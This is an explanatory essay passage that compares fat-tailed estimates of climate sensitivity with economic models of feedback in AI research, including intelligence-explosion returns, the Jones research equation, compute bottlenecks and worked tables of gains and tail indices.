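The same evidence can give very different tails, depending on the researcher's prior, or starting belief. In Bayesian statistics, the researcher multiplies the prior by the probability of the evidence given each possible value to get the final distribution. Even a flat prior, which treats all values of a quantity as equally likely, is not neutral, because a prior that is flat in f is far from flat in sensitivity. A flat prior on sensitivity makes an f between 0.8 and 0.9 ten times as likely as one between 0.5 and 0.6.

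The table applies both priors to the same evidence, an estimate of f = 0.65 with a normal error of 0.13. A flat prior on sensitivity needs an upper limit, so both priors use the same limits.

| Prior | Highest sensitivity allowed | Above 4.5 °C | Above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in f | 10 °C | 23% | 2% |
| Flat in f | 20 °C | 25% | 5% |
| Flat in sensitivity | 10 °C | 53% | 12% |
| Flat in sensitivity | 20 °C | 64% | 32% |

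Replacing a flat prior on f with a flat prior on sensitivity up to 20 °C makes a sensitivity above 8 °C six times as likely. The answer also depends heavily on the 20 °C limit, which isn't based on the evidence. With that limit, the flat prior on sensitivity gives a 60% chance of exceeding 8 °C before any climate evidence is considered. A flat prior on f between 0 and 1 is also biased, since it gives a 50% chance that sensitivity is below 2.4 °C.

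Roe and Baker say the factor 1/ΔT² in their formula is a mathematical result, not a prior assumption. That is true of the derivation, but anyone who uses the formula to estimate real warming in effect adopts a flat prior on f and has to defend that choice.

Annan attributes most of the long tails in the literature to flat priors on sensitivity and to using only a small part of the evidence at a time. He lists observations that each point to a moderate or low sensitivity, including thirty years of steady warming, the brief cooling after two large volcanic eruptions, and satellite measurements of the planet's energy balance. If a second estimate of f, equally precise and fully independent, also gave 0.65, the chance of sensitivity exceeding 8 °C would fall from 5% to 1.4% under the flat prior on f, and from 32% to 10% under the flat prior on sensitivity, with the limit at 20 °C. Both tails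 would shrink by about 70%, though the prior would still matter.

RealClimate reports that in 2006 Annan and Julia Hargreaves combined twentieth-century observations with evidence from the last ice age, and found a mean sensitivity near 3 °C and a high probability that it is below 4.5 °C. The gain from combining evidence depends on the errors being independent, which is hard to check. As a reason for caution, RealClimate also mentions that climate models struggle to reproduce the extreme warmth of the Eocene, roughly 50 million years ago, which a high sensitivity could help to explain.

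Annan also rejects the idea that part of the uncertainty is a property of the climate itself, which Roe and Baker gave as one reason σ might never shrink. He imagines doubling carbon dioxide, waiting 200 years and measuring the average temperature over 30 years. Repeating this in a climate model from different starting weather changes the result by less than 0.1 °C, he says, so sensitivity is a definite number that scientists do not yet know. If he is right, any lower limit on σ would have to come from the limits of measurement and understanding.

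### A fat tail without feedback

The economist Martin Weitzman derived a fat tail without relying on feedback in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), using a standard statistical result about estimating an unknown spread from few observations. He used the fat tail to argue that unlikely extremes could dominate any comparison of the costs and benefits of climate policy.

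Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation s are both unknown, and there are only n observations. When s is far larger than the scatter of the observations, the probability of seeing them so close together falls as 1/sⁿ. The range of plausible means widens in proportion to s, so averaging over the unknown mean gives back one factor of s and leaves 1/sⁿ⁻¹. With a prior that treats every doubling of s as equally likely, the chance that the true standard deviation exceeds s also falls as 1/sⁿ⁻¹. Very large outcomes occur mainly when the standard deviation is very large, so the chance of an outcome beyond y falls as 1/yⁿ⁻¹, which is a power law with tail index n − 1, even though the quantity itself follows a normal distribution.

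With five observations, the chance that the next one exceeds their average by five standard deviations is about 1 in 400,000 if the standard deviation is known exactly, but about 1 in 190 if it is estimated from those five observations.

A fat tail in an estimate of climate sensitivity therefore does not prove that feedback produced it. The two routes respond differently to evidence. In Weitzman's, the tail index rises with the number of observations, and thirty observations would give an index of 29. In Roe and Baker's, more evidence reduces the probability in the tail, but the index stays at 1 as long as the density of f is above zero at f = 1. Scientists cannot measure the index directly to see which route applies, because the Earth has only one climate sensitivity.

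## The returns that decide whether AI research speeds up

AI research has a feedback loop like the climate's, but it runs through research work instead of energy. Better AI systems add to the research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so whether it speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as a problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself.

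### The comparison with a chain reaction

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, starts with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The key number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to.

Fermi's team controlled k with a rod that absorbed neutrons. As they pulled the rod out in six-inch steps, the number of neutrons rose each time and then steadied, as the loudspeaker's sound does when f is below one. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the number doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, until the team shut the reaction down. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the prompt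 neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In one of the three cases Yudkowsky describes for AI, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one and the gains are hardly worth reinvesting. Suppose the gain from work on improvement is only the natural logarithm of the amount of work. A million units of work then gain 13.8 units, and reinvesting those adds about 0.00001 of a unit.

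In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy has behaved this way for decades, growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they produce. Any single AI would contribute little to an economy of billions of people, so growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work.

In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above one. Yudkowsky argues for this case from human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection to produce each smarter species. He adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms.

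These are informal arguments for different positions, and Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. He points out that a capable AI would look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out. He therefore thinks the problem belongs more to economics than to physics.

The critical value also means something different in the two cases. In the pile, k = 1 separates a level that settles down from one that grows exponentially. AI software already improves roughly exponentially with people doing most of the research, so the interesting threshold is between growth that slows down and growth that speeds up.

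### The research equation

Economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord explains how recent models apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the software level, which measures how efficiently AI systems turn computing power into useful cognitive work, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most one, measures how strongly extra labour speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and need more coordination. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software level rises.

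Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of software falls as the software level, A, rises. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles. It stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when software grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. That ratio is the returns parameter, r. If r is 2 and research labour grows by 10% a year, the steady growth rate of software is about 20% a year.

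Now suppose that AI does all the research. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then L = C × A, because doubling the software level doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

A higher software level A now multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, because it supplies more researchers, and divides it by A^β, because it makes discoveries harder.

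- If λ is smaller than β, r is below one and the growth rate falls as software improves. Progress fades.
- If λ equals β, r is one and growth stays exponential.
- If λ is larger than β, r is above one and the growth rate rises as software improves. Progress accelerates without any more chips or people.

The software level can keep rising without limit even as its percentage gain shrinks each year. With λ = 1 and β = 2, for example, r is 0.5 and the level rises by the same amount every year.

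Computing power C appears in the growth rate but not in the exponent of A. With λ = 1, doubling C doubles the growth rate without changing the regime.

Since A measures efficiency, the equation describes an AI research workforce that grows in number but not in intelligence. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name for the result when r is above one. He considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do some of both.

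Ord also uses the letter r differently, for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. His r exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β does. The ratio is easier to estimate from past growth, but the exponent determines how sharply progress accelerates. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 2, Ord's r is 1.5, and each doubling of the software level takes 71% as long as the previous one. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but Ord's r is 1.25 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the previous one.

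### Three successive doublings

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a worked example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and progress depends only on the number of papers. The first doubling of the software level takes two papers, and each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The table shows three ways the number of papers needed for the next doubling might grow. The values of r follow from the formulas above, with λ = 1.

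| Regime | r | Papers needed for doublings 1, 2 and 3 | AI researchers at work | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 0.63 | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 1.71 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Discoveries get harder in all three rows, but progress still accelerates in the last row because the number of papers needed grows by half while the workforce doubles. If the pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into eight months, which is the kind of singularity Ord studies.

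Software can still improve rapidly for a while when r is below one. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in slightly less than a year. Forethought thought this might be similar to the combined yearly gains at the time from better software, better chips and higher spending. Knowing r is therefore enough to judge whether progress will accelerate, but not whether it will be slow enough for society to cope with.

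If r were a fixed property of research, a value of exactly one would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might still keep growth close to exponential by adding restrictions when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic.

### Partial automation and several loops

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research and better software increases its labour in proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, expressed in elasticities, that also covers partial automation. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same.

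Better algorithms affect the speed of further discovery in two ways. They affect it directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder to find. They also raise the capability of AI systems, which then contribute more to research. The strength of this longer path is the product of its two elasticities, from algorithms to capability and from capability to discovery. Progress accelerates by itself if

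direct effect + (algorithms to capability × capability to discovery) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, so that 1% better algorithms would raise the speed of discovery by 0.5% even if AI gave no help. If the path through AI capability adds 0.3, the total is 0.8 and progress fades. If AI becomes more useful and the path adds 0.6, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. In the Jones equation, the direct effect is 1 − β. With full automation, the path through AI capability adds λ, so the total is again the exponent 1 + λ − β.

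The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that the direct effect alone is well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors. This is why steady progress in those industries has needed more and more researchers.

The condition can also take the form of a product:

r × (research effort gained from 1% more capability) × (capability gained from 1% better algorithms) > 1

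If r is 1.5 but 1% better algorithms add only 0.5% to total research effort, because people still do much of the work, the product is 0.75 and progress fades. To reach the threshold of one, 1% better algorithms would have to add 0.67%. Even full automation doesn't guarantee reaching it, since r may be below one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They tentatively place current AI below the threshold but think the loop has been getting stronger.

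Elasticities can change as software improves, so crossing the threshold may produce only a temporary "growth spurt". Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes whose computing costs add up, where AI can improve only one of them. If each process accounts for half the cost, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55%, and making it a thousand times as efficient reduces the total to just over 50%. The total can't fall below half, so further gains from AI get smaller and smaller unless it also starts to improve the other process.

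Progress could also accelerate in some abilities and not in others. The feedback loop depends on AI getting better at finding improvements to AI, a task whose results are often easy to check, but not on AI getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in economic output.

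### Loops through the wider economy

The discussion so far has assumed fixed computing power. But more capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens within AI companies. It could also happen across a whole economy, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

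Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) worked out the threshold for any number of such loops. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result using a table, or matrix, of elasticities. Here is an invented example with only software and computing power.

| | Additions to software | Additions to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more software | 0.6% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 1% more computing power | 0.5% faster | 0.6% faster |

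If only software improved, its growth would slow, because 1% more software speeds up additions to it by only 0.6%. The same is true of computing power. But 1% more of both speeds up additions to each by 1.1%. Additions then grow faster than the stocks they add to, so both growth rates rise.

If the numbers were less symmetrical, a 1% increase in everything would not speed up all the additions equally. But one mix of increases would still produce increases in the same proportions, scaled up or down by a single factor. That factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, 1.1 in this example, and growth accelerates if it exceeds one. With a single loop, the eigenvalue is that loop's total elasticity, and the condition is the one Cunningham and colleagues give for software alone.

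Some feedback loops work through hardware rather than better algorithms. More capable AI could raise output enough to pay for more training chips, which would make AI more capable still. If that loop were strong enough, progress could accelerate even with r below one. An estimate of r for software research can therefore help rule out an acceleration on fixed hardware, but it cannot rule out one that also depends on adding hardware.

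### The reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, states the threshold in a form that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. He asks whether a small extra improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle. His reproduction number is

(gain × share that survives) / rate at which progress gets harder

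The gain is the increase in research productivity that a more capable AI could provide. The share that survives is the fraction of that gain left after losses between an AI system's suggestions and a working successor. Some ideas fail evaluation, some wait for human review, and some need experiments that nobody has the capacity to run. People can stay involved without lowering this share much if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently.

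If the Jones equation holds, AI does all the research, and none of the gain is lost, then Burtsev's number equals r, the ratio λ/β, where λ is the gain and β is the rate at which progress gets harder. If r is 1.5 but only 60% of the gain survives, Burtsev's number is 0.9 and improvements die out.

Burtsev emphasises that rapid progress is not evidence of a number above one, because more computing power or human effort speeds up progress without changing the number, as C does in the Jones equation. Progress in a system that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary, steady acceleration at first. The slope of a benchmark score does not distinguish the two cases, so researchers would have to measure the gain and the growing difficulty over several development cycles.

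Rising difficulty can also end a period of acceleration. Burtsev considers a type of AI system whose capability has an effective limit, which he sets at 1, with today's level at 0. In his reference case, the rate at which progress gets harder is 2/(1 − x) at capability x, so it starts at 2 and increases without bound near the limit. If the surviving gain stays at 5, the reproduction number is 2.5 at the start, 1.25 halfway to the limit and 0.5 at x = 0.8. It falls below one after x = 0.6, where progress continues but no longer amplifies itself. A new kind of architecture could raise the limit and restart the process.

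The same mathematics applies to several laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and improvements borrowed from the other add 0.4. Neither laboratory's feedback would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev concludes that a research ecosystem can accelerate by itself even when no single member could.

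### When computing power holds back research

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort as a combination of the two and ask how easily more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are good substitutes if the elasticity is above one and poor substitutes if it is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits what the other can achieve.

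The next table applies their type of model to full automation with fixed computing power. It assumes that r is 3 and that 1% more thinking initially adds 0.5% to research effort. Loop strength is r multiplied by that percentage, and progress accelerates while it is above one.

| Software level | Loop strength, poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) | Loop strength, intermediate (elasticity 1) | Loop strength, good substitutes (elasticity 2) |
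|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

All three loops begin equally strong. If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, the loop weakens as it runs, because each doubling of the AI workforce adds less than the last. The first doubling raises research effort by 33%, the second by 20% and the third by 11%. However many AI researchers there are, research effort can never exceed twice its starting level. Progress therefore speeds up only until the software level has doubled once, and then begins to slow. If thinking and experiments are good substitutes, the loop gets stronger, because research depends less and less on the fixed supply of experiments.

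Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a lasting explosion in each case. With good substitutes, the condition is r > 1. In the intermediate case, r multiplied by the weight of thinking in research effort must exceed 1, so r must exceed 2 if the weight is half. With poor substitutes, discoveries would have to get easier as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. These conditions are for growth without end, so they do not rule out a short burst like the one in the table's second column.

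Forethought gives several reasons why experiments might not hold back research for long. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could choose experiments more carefully, fix errors before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools for existing models. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

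More importantly, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of the software level doubles both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, then research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. Experiments no longer limit research, and research again speeds up if r > 1.

In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, computing power could still limit AI research. Suppose that only experiments close in size to the largest current models are informative. The number of these experiments a company can run depends on the ratio of its research computing power to the computing power it uses to train its largest model. Better algorithms stretch both equally, so they don't change this number. The bottleneck then depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size or have to run larger experiments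 as the best models improve.

Past progress gives limited guidance because computing power grew rapidly throughout. Forethought concedes that researchers may have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale of computing, and that easy discoveries would run out faster if the scale stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, from data on four AI companies, suggest that research labour and computing power are good substitutes in their basic model but poor substitutes in their model based on large experiments.

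## Where the climate formula reappears in models of AI progress

The condition r > 1 shows whether software progress will speed up, but not how fast it will become. Climate scientists use the formula 1/(1 − f) when they convert a feedback factor f into degrees of warming. The same formula gives the speed of AI progress in two versions of the Jones model. The returns parameter r takes the place of f when computing power keeps growing. If computing power is fixed, a different quantity replaces f, and the critical value of r is no longer one.

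The derivations below start from equations that economists already use for AI research, and each needs only a few lines of algebra. The derivations themselves are not taken from the AI literature. Ord, Burtsev and Yudkowsky compare AI feedback to microphones, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, but not to climate sensitivity.

### How the growth rate itself grows

When AI does all the research, the growth rate of software is

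g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and an exponent multiplies the growth rate of whatever it is attached to. If computing power grows at the rate gC, then

growth rate of g = λ × gC + (λ − β) × g

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version of this equation to estimate r from past data. The first term is the effect of extra chips. The second is the effect of better software, which is positive if r is above one and negative if r is below one.

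### Research with growing computing power

Suppose r is below one. The second term then slows growth, and it does so more strongly the faster software grows. The growth rate therefore settles where the two terms cancel. Setting λ × gC equal to (β − λ) × g and dividing by β gives

g = r × gC/(1 − r)

To find the response without feedback, suppose a company keeps improving its software but runs its AI researchers on the old version. Its research labour then grows only as fast as its chips, and software grows r times as fast as research labour, so

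g = r × gC

Feedback multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − r), which is the gain formula with r in place of f.

The feedback works in passes, as in the loudspeaker example. Doubling computing power doubles the AI workforce, which leads to r doublings of software. Those add r doublings to the workforce, which lead to r² more doublings of software, and so on. At r = 0.8, the sum r + r² + … is 4 doublings of software. The workforce has then doubled five times, once from chips and four times from software, and 0.8 × 5 = 4 confirms the sum.

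The table's last column uses an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

| r | Gain | Software doublings per doubling of computing power, without feedback | With feedback | Yearly growth of software if computing power grows 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 120-fold |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 7 billion-fold |

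The model is no longer credible when it gives the 7 billion figure, because software on given hardware has effective limits. But as r approaches its critical value, the gain grows in the same way as in the climate formula. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the gain, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples it.

In models of AI progress, the Earth's temperature corresponds to a growth rate rather than a level of ability. Steady growth in computing power eventually produces steady growth in software, as a steady amount of extra energy eventually produces a steady amount of warming. The match is closest for the AI research workforce, which grows at gC + g. By the formula above, this equals gC/(1 − r), just as ΔT equals ΔT0/(1 − f).

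### Partial automation and several loops

AI does not yet do all the research. Suppose that 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by s%, 1% more human labour raises it by (1 − s)%, and s stays constant. If the number of human researchers grows at the rate gH, research effort grows at

(1 − s) × gH + s × (gC + g)

Steady software growth is r times this. Collecting the g terms gives

g = r × [(1 − s) × gH + s × gC]/(1 − s × r)

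The gain is 1/(1 − s × r), so the feedback factor here is the loop strength, s × r. More generally, the product of three elasticities in Cunningham and colleagues' threshold condition acts as the feedback factor while that product is below one.

The next table shows the case where r is 1.5 and people and chips increase at the same rate. Without feedback, software would double 1.5 times each time people and chips double.

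| Weight of AI labour, s | Loop strength, s × r | Gain | Software doublings per doubling of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.53 | 0.8 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 0.63 | 0.95 | 20 | 30 |

Raising the weight of AI labour from 0.53 to 0.63 quadruples the speed of progress. At 0.67 the loop reaches its critical value.

The weight s is hard to observe directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. So s would be the share spent on running AI researchers, but they found no data on that share. Their rough calibration, which uses a different method, implies a loop strength of about 0.6 since coding agents appeared. If it stayed at that level, software would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop.

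The climate rule that feedback factors add also has a counterpart. When the money that AI earns pays for more chips and data, Cunningham and colleagues find three loops. One runs through better algorithms, one through the chips and data used for training, and one through the chips used for experiments and for running AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if the three strengths add up to more than one. If they add up to less, solving the same equations for steady growth gives

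gain = 1/(1 − sum of the three strengths)

With invented strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loops would have gains of 2, 1.25 and about 1.1 separately, and 5 together.

All of these formulas assume constant weights, but the weights change in Whitfill and Wu's case of poor substitutes. Experiments become the scarce input, and research effort ends up growing only as fast as computing power. Software then grows at r × gC, the rate without feedback, and the gain falls to 1 whatever the value of r. As with the extra term in Zaliapin and Ghil's climate equation, the feedback weakens as the response grows, and the fat tail disappears.

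### The tail of possible growth rates

With constant weights, uncertainty about the loop strength produces a fat tail in the eventual growth rate, by the same rule as for warming. If p(1) is the probability density of the loop strength at one, then

chance that the gain exceeds G ≈ p(1)/G

The tail index is again 1.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a distribution for loop strength that can stand in for current uncertainty. It applies to the moment when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The distribution is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table applies this range to a company with growing computing power and compares this range with Roe and Baker's worked example.

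| Outcome | Climate | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Gain above 5 | 12% | 10% |
| Gain above 10 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Gain above 100 | 0.09% | 0.46% |
| Feedback factor of one or more | 0.4% | 58% |

The first three rows count only feedback factors below one. In these rows, the chance of a gain above 5 is nearly the same in both fields, but the chance of a gain above 100 is about five times as high for AI. The power law also becomes accurate at much lower gains for AI. At a gain of 5 it gives 9%, close to the exact 10%, whereas in the climate example it gives under 2% instead of 12%. This is because the climate example's normal curve falls steeply as f approaches one, while Forethought's distribution is nearly flat there.

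Climate and AI differ greatly in the last row. For climate, a feedback factor of one or more is a remote possibility that Roe and Baker could leave out of their distribution. For AI it is the more likely outcome, and the formula gives no eventual growth rate in that case. The tail of index 1 describes only the 42% of cases in which growth settles down.

### Research with fixed computing power

If computing power stops growing, only the second term remains:

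growth rate of g = (λ − β) × g

When a quantity's growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself, its reciprocal changes by the same amount every year. Here 1/g falls by λ − β a year. If software grows at g0 when AI takes over the research, then after T years

1/g = 1/g0 − (λ − β) × T

Turning this upside down gives

g = g0/(1 − (λ − β) × g0 × T)

This has the same form as the climate formula. The response without feedback is g0, and the feedback factor is (λ − β) × g0 × T, where λ and β are the research parameters, g0 is the initial speed and T is how long the process has been running.

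Forethought assumes software has recently doubled every three months, a growth rate of about 2.8 a year. The table rounds this to 3 and shows the position after one year.

| λ − β | Feedback factor | Speed after one year | Time per doubling at that speed | Rise in software level over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 months | 20-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 2.4 months | 26-fold |
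| 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.1 months | 98-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 8 days | 2,150-fold |

Adding up the doublings one at a time confirms the third row. With λ − β at 0.2, the first doubling takes 2.6 months and each later one takes 87% as long as the one before. The first six take 11.3 months, leaving time in the year for about 0.6 of another. The total of about 6.6 doublings is a 98-fold rise. Each doubling raises the speed by 15%, so over the year it rises 2.5-fold, from 3 to 7.5.

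The value 0.05 comes from Forethought's median estimates, λ = 0.3 (which includes the weight of thinking) and β = 0.25. For a typical case in which progress does accelerate, the same paper suggests a difference λ − β of about 0.18, close to the third row. A difference of 0.3 requires values near the favourable end of the paper's ranges, such as λ = 0.6 with r = 2.

A small error in λ − β matters much more when λ − β is large. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the speed after a year from 3.5 to 3.7, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.31 increases that speed from 30 to 43. Ord warns that all the feedback loops he studies are extremely sensitive to small differences near their borderlines, while existing measurements of AI ability are rough and noisy.

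One refinement by Forethought shows how large the effect can be. Developers have to retrain AI systems, and as progress gets faster they have to shorten each training run, so some software improvements go into faster training instead of more capable systems. In the model, this lowers λ − β from 0.3 to 0.23, which cuts the speed after a year from 30 to 10. When λ − β starts at 0.05, the refinement makes almost no difference.

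#### Where the critical value lies

The feedback factor reaches one when (λ − β) × g0 × T = 1. Since λ = r × β, this happens at

r = 1 + 1/(β × g0 × T)

With β = 0.25 and g0 = 3, the critical value of r is 2.33 for a period of one year, 1.67 for two years, 1.27 for five and 1.13 for ten. It approaches one as the period lengthens but always stays above it.

With fixed computing power, the speed of software progress changes smoothly as r passes 1. After a year, software that started at a speed of 3 would be growing at 2.9 if r is 0.95, at 3.0 if r is 1 and at 3.1 if r is 1.05. An r of 0.95 implies this slight slowdown if computing power is fixed, but a gain of 20, or a twentyfold speed-up, if companies keep adding chips.

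With fixed computing power, the feedback changes from negative to positive at r = 1, which corresponds to f = 0 in the climate. In the simple model, any positive feedback leads to a runaway, because the feedback factor grows with time and eventually reaches one whenever λ − β is positive. Positive feedback in the climate doesn't always cause a runaway, because the Earth's feedback factor doesn't rise simply with time.

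The initial speed matters as much as the length of the period, because the formula contains only their product. The figure of 3 a year applies if software progress is still at today's pace when AI takes over. Forethought expects full automation to immediately multiply that pace by 2 to 32, with a median of 8. A factor of 8 would raise g0 to about 22 a year and lower the one-year critical value of r from 2.33 to 1.18, just below the paper's median estimate of 1.2.

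Across the paper's ranges for λ and r, the feedback factor reaches one within a year in about 2% of cases if the initial speed is 3 and in about half if it is 22. These percentages do not account for the effective limits on software that the paper's model includes.

The critical value of r also depends on which parameter is held fixed. The formula above holds β fixed. If λ is fixed at 0.3 instead, a higher r means a lower β. Since β can't fall below zero, λ − β can't exceed 0.3, and from an initial speed of 3 the feedback factor can't exceed 0.9 within a year, however high r is. A distribution for r alone therefore doesn't determine the tail of possible speeds.

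### How the choice of measure changes the tail

Measured by its speed, an extreme takeoff on fixed computing power has a tail index of 1, as climate sensitivity does. Measured by the level of software, the same takeoff has a different index. Adding up the growth over the period gives

rise in software level = (1/(1 − f))^(1/(λ−β))

where f is the feedback factor. As f approaches one, λ − β approaches 1/(g0 × T), so the rise is roughly the gain raised to the power g0 × T. If the initial speed is 3 and the period is one year, a gain ten times as large means a software level a thousand times as high. The tail index of the level is therefore 1/(g0 × T), or one third.

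The table shows the effect when f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. That assumption is only for illustration.

| Chance of a more extreme outcome | Feedback factor | Speed after one year | Software level, as a multiple of its start | Powers of ten gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9 | 30 | 2,150 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 300 | 1.15 million | 6.1 |
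| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 3,000 | 1 billion | 9.0 |

Each row gives one future's speed, its software level, and the base-10 logarithm of that level. From the second row on, outcomes ten times as rare have ten times the speed and roughly a thousand times the software level, so the logarithm rises by only about three. The logarithm therefore has an exponential tail, which is thinner than any power law. Its average is 2.1, while the average speed and the average level are both infinite.

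Futures rank in the same order under every measure, so the 1-in-100 outcome is the same future in every column. But averages and tail indices change with the measure, so anyone who argues that extreme outcomes dominate the average has to justify their choice of measure.

#### Measures of intelligence

For the climate, the choice of scale is easy because degrees appear directly in the laws that govern melting ice, the moisture air can hold and the heat stored in the ocean. Taking the logarithm of warming would also thin its tail, but few people would prefer that scale.

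AI ability has no such unit. Ord identifies two problems. First, researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Most AI tests count how many tasks a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, meaning its ability per unit of input. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

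Chess has the second problem even though it has a clear ranking. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Ord is not sure there is a fact about which description is better.

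General AI ability raises the same difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests and has risen by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If better software counts the same way as more compute, and if the pattern held far beyond past data, an outcome ten times as rare in the table would be about 45 points higher. By comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. Measured in index points, an extreme takeoff has only an exponential tail. But for convenience they define capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale the tail index would be about 0.05.

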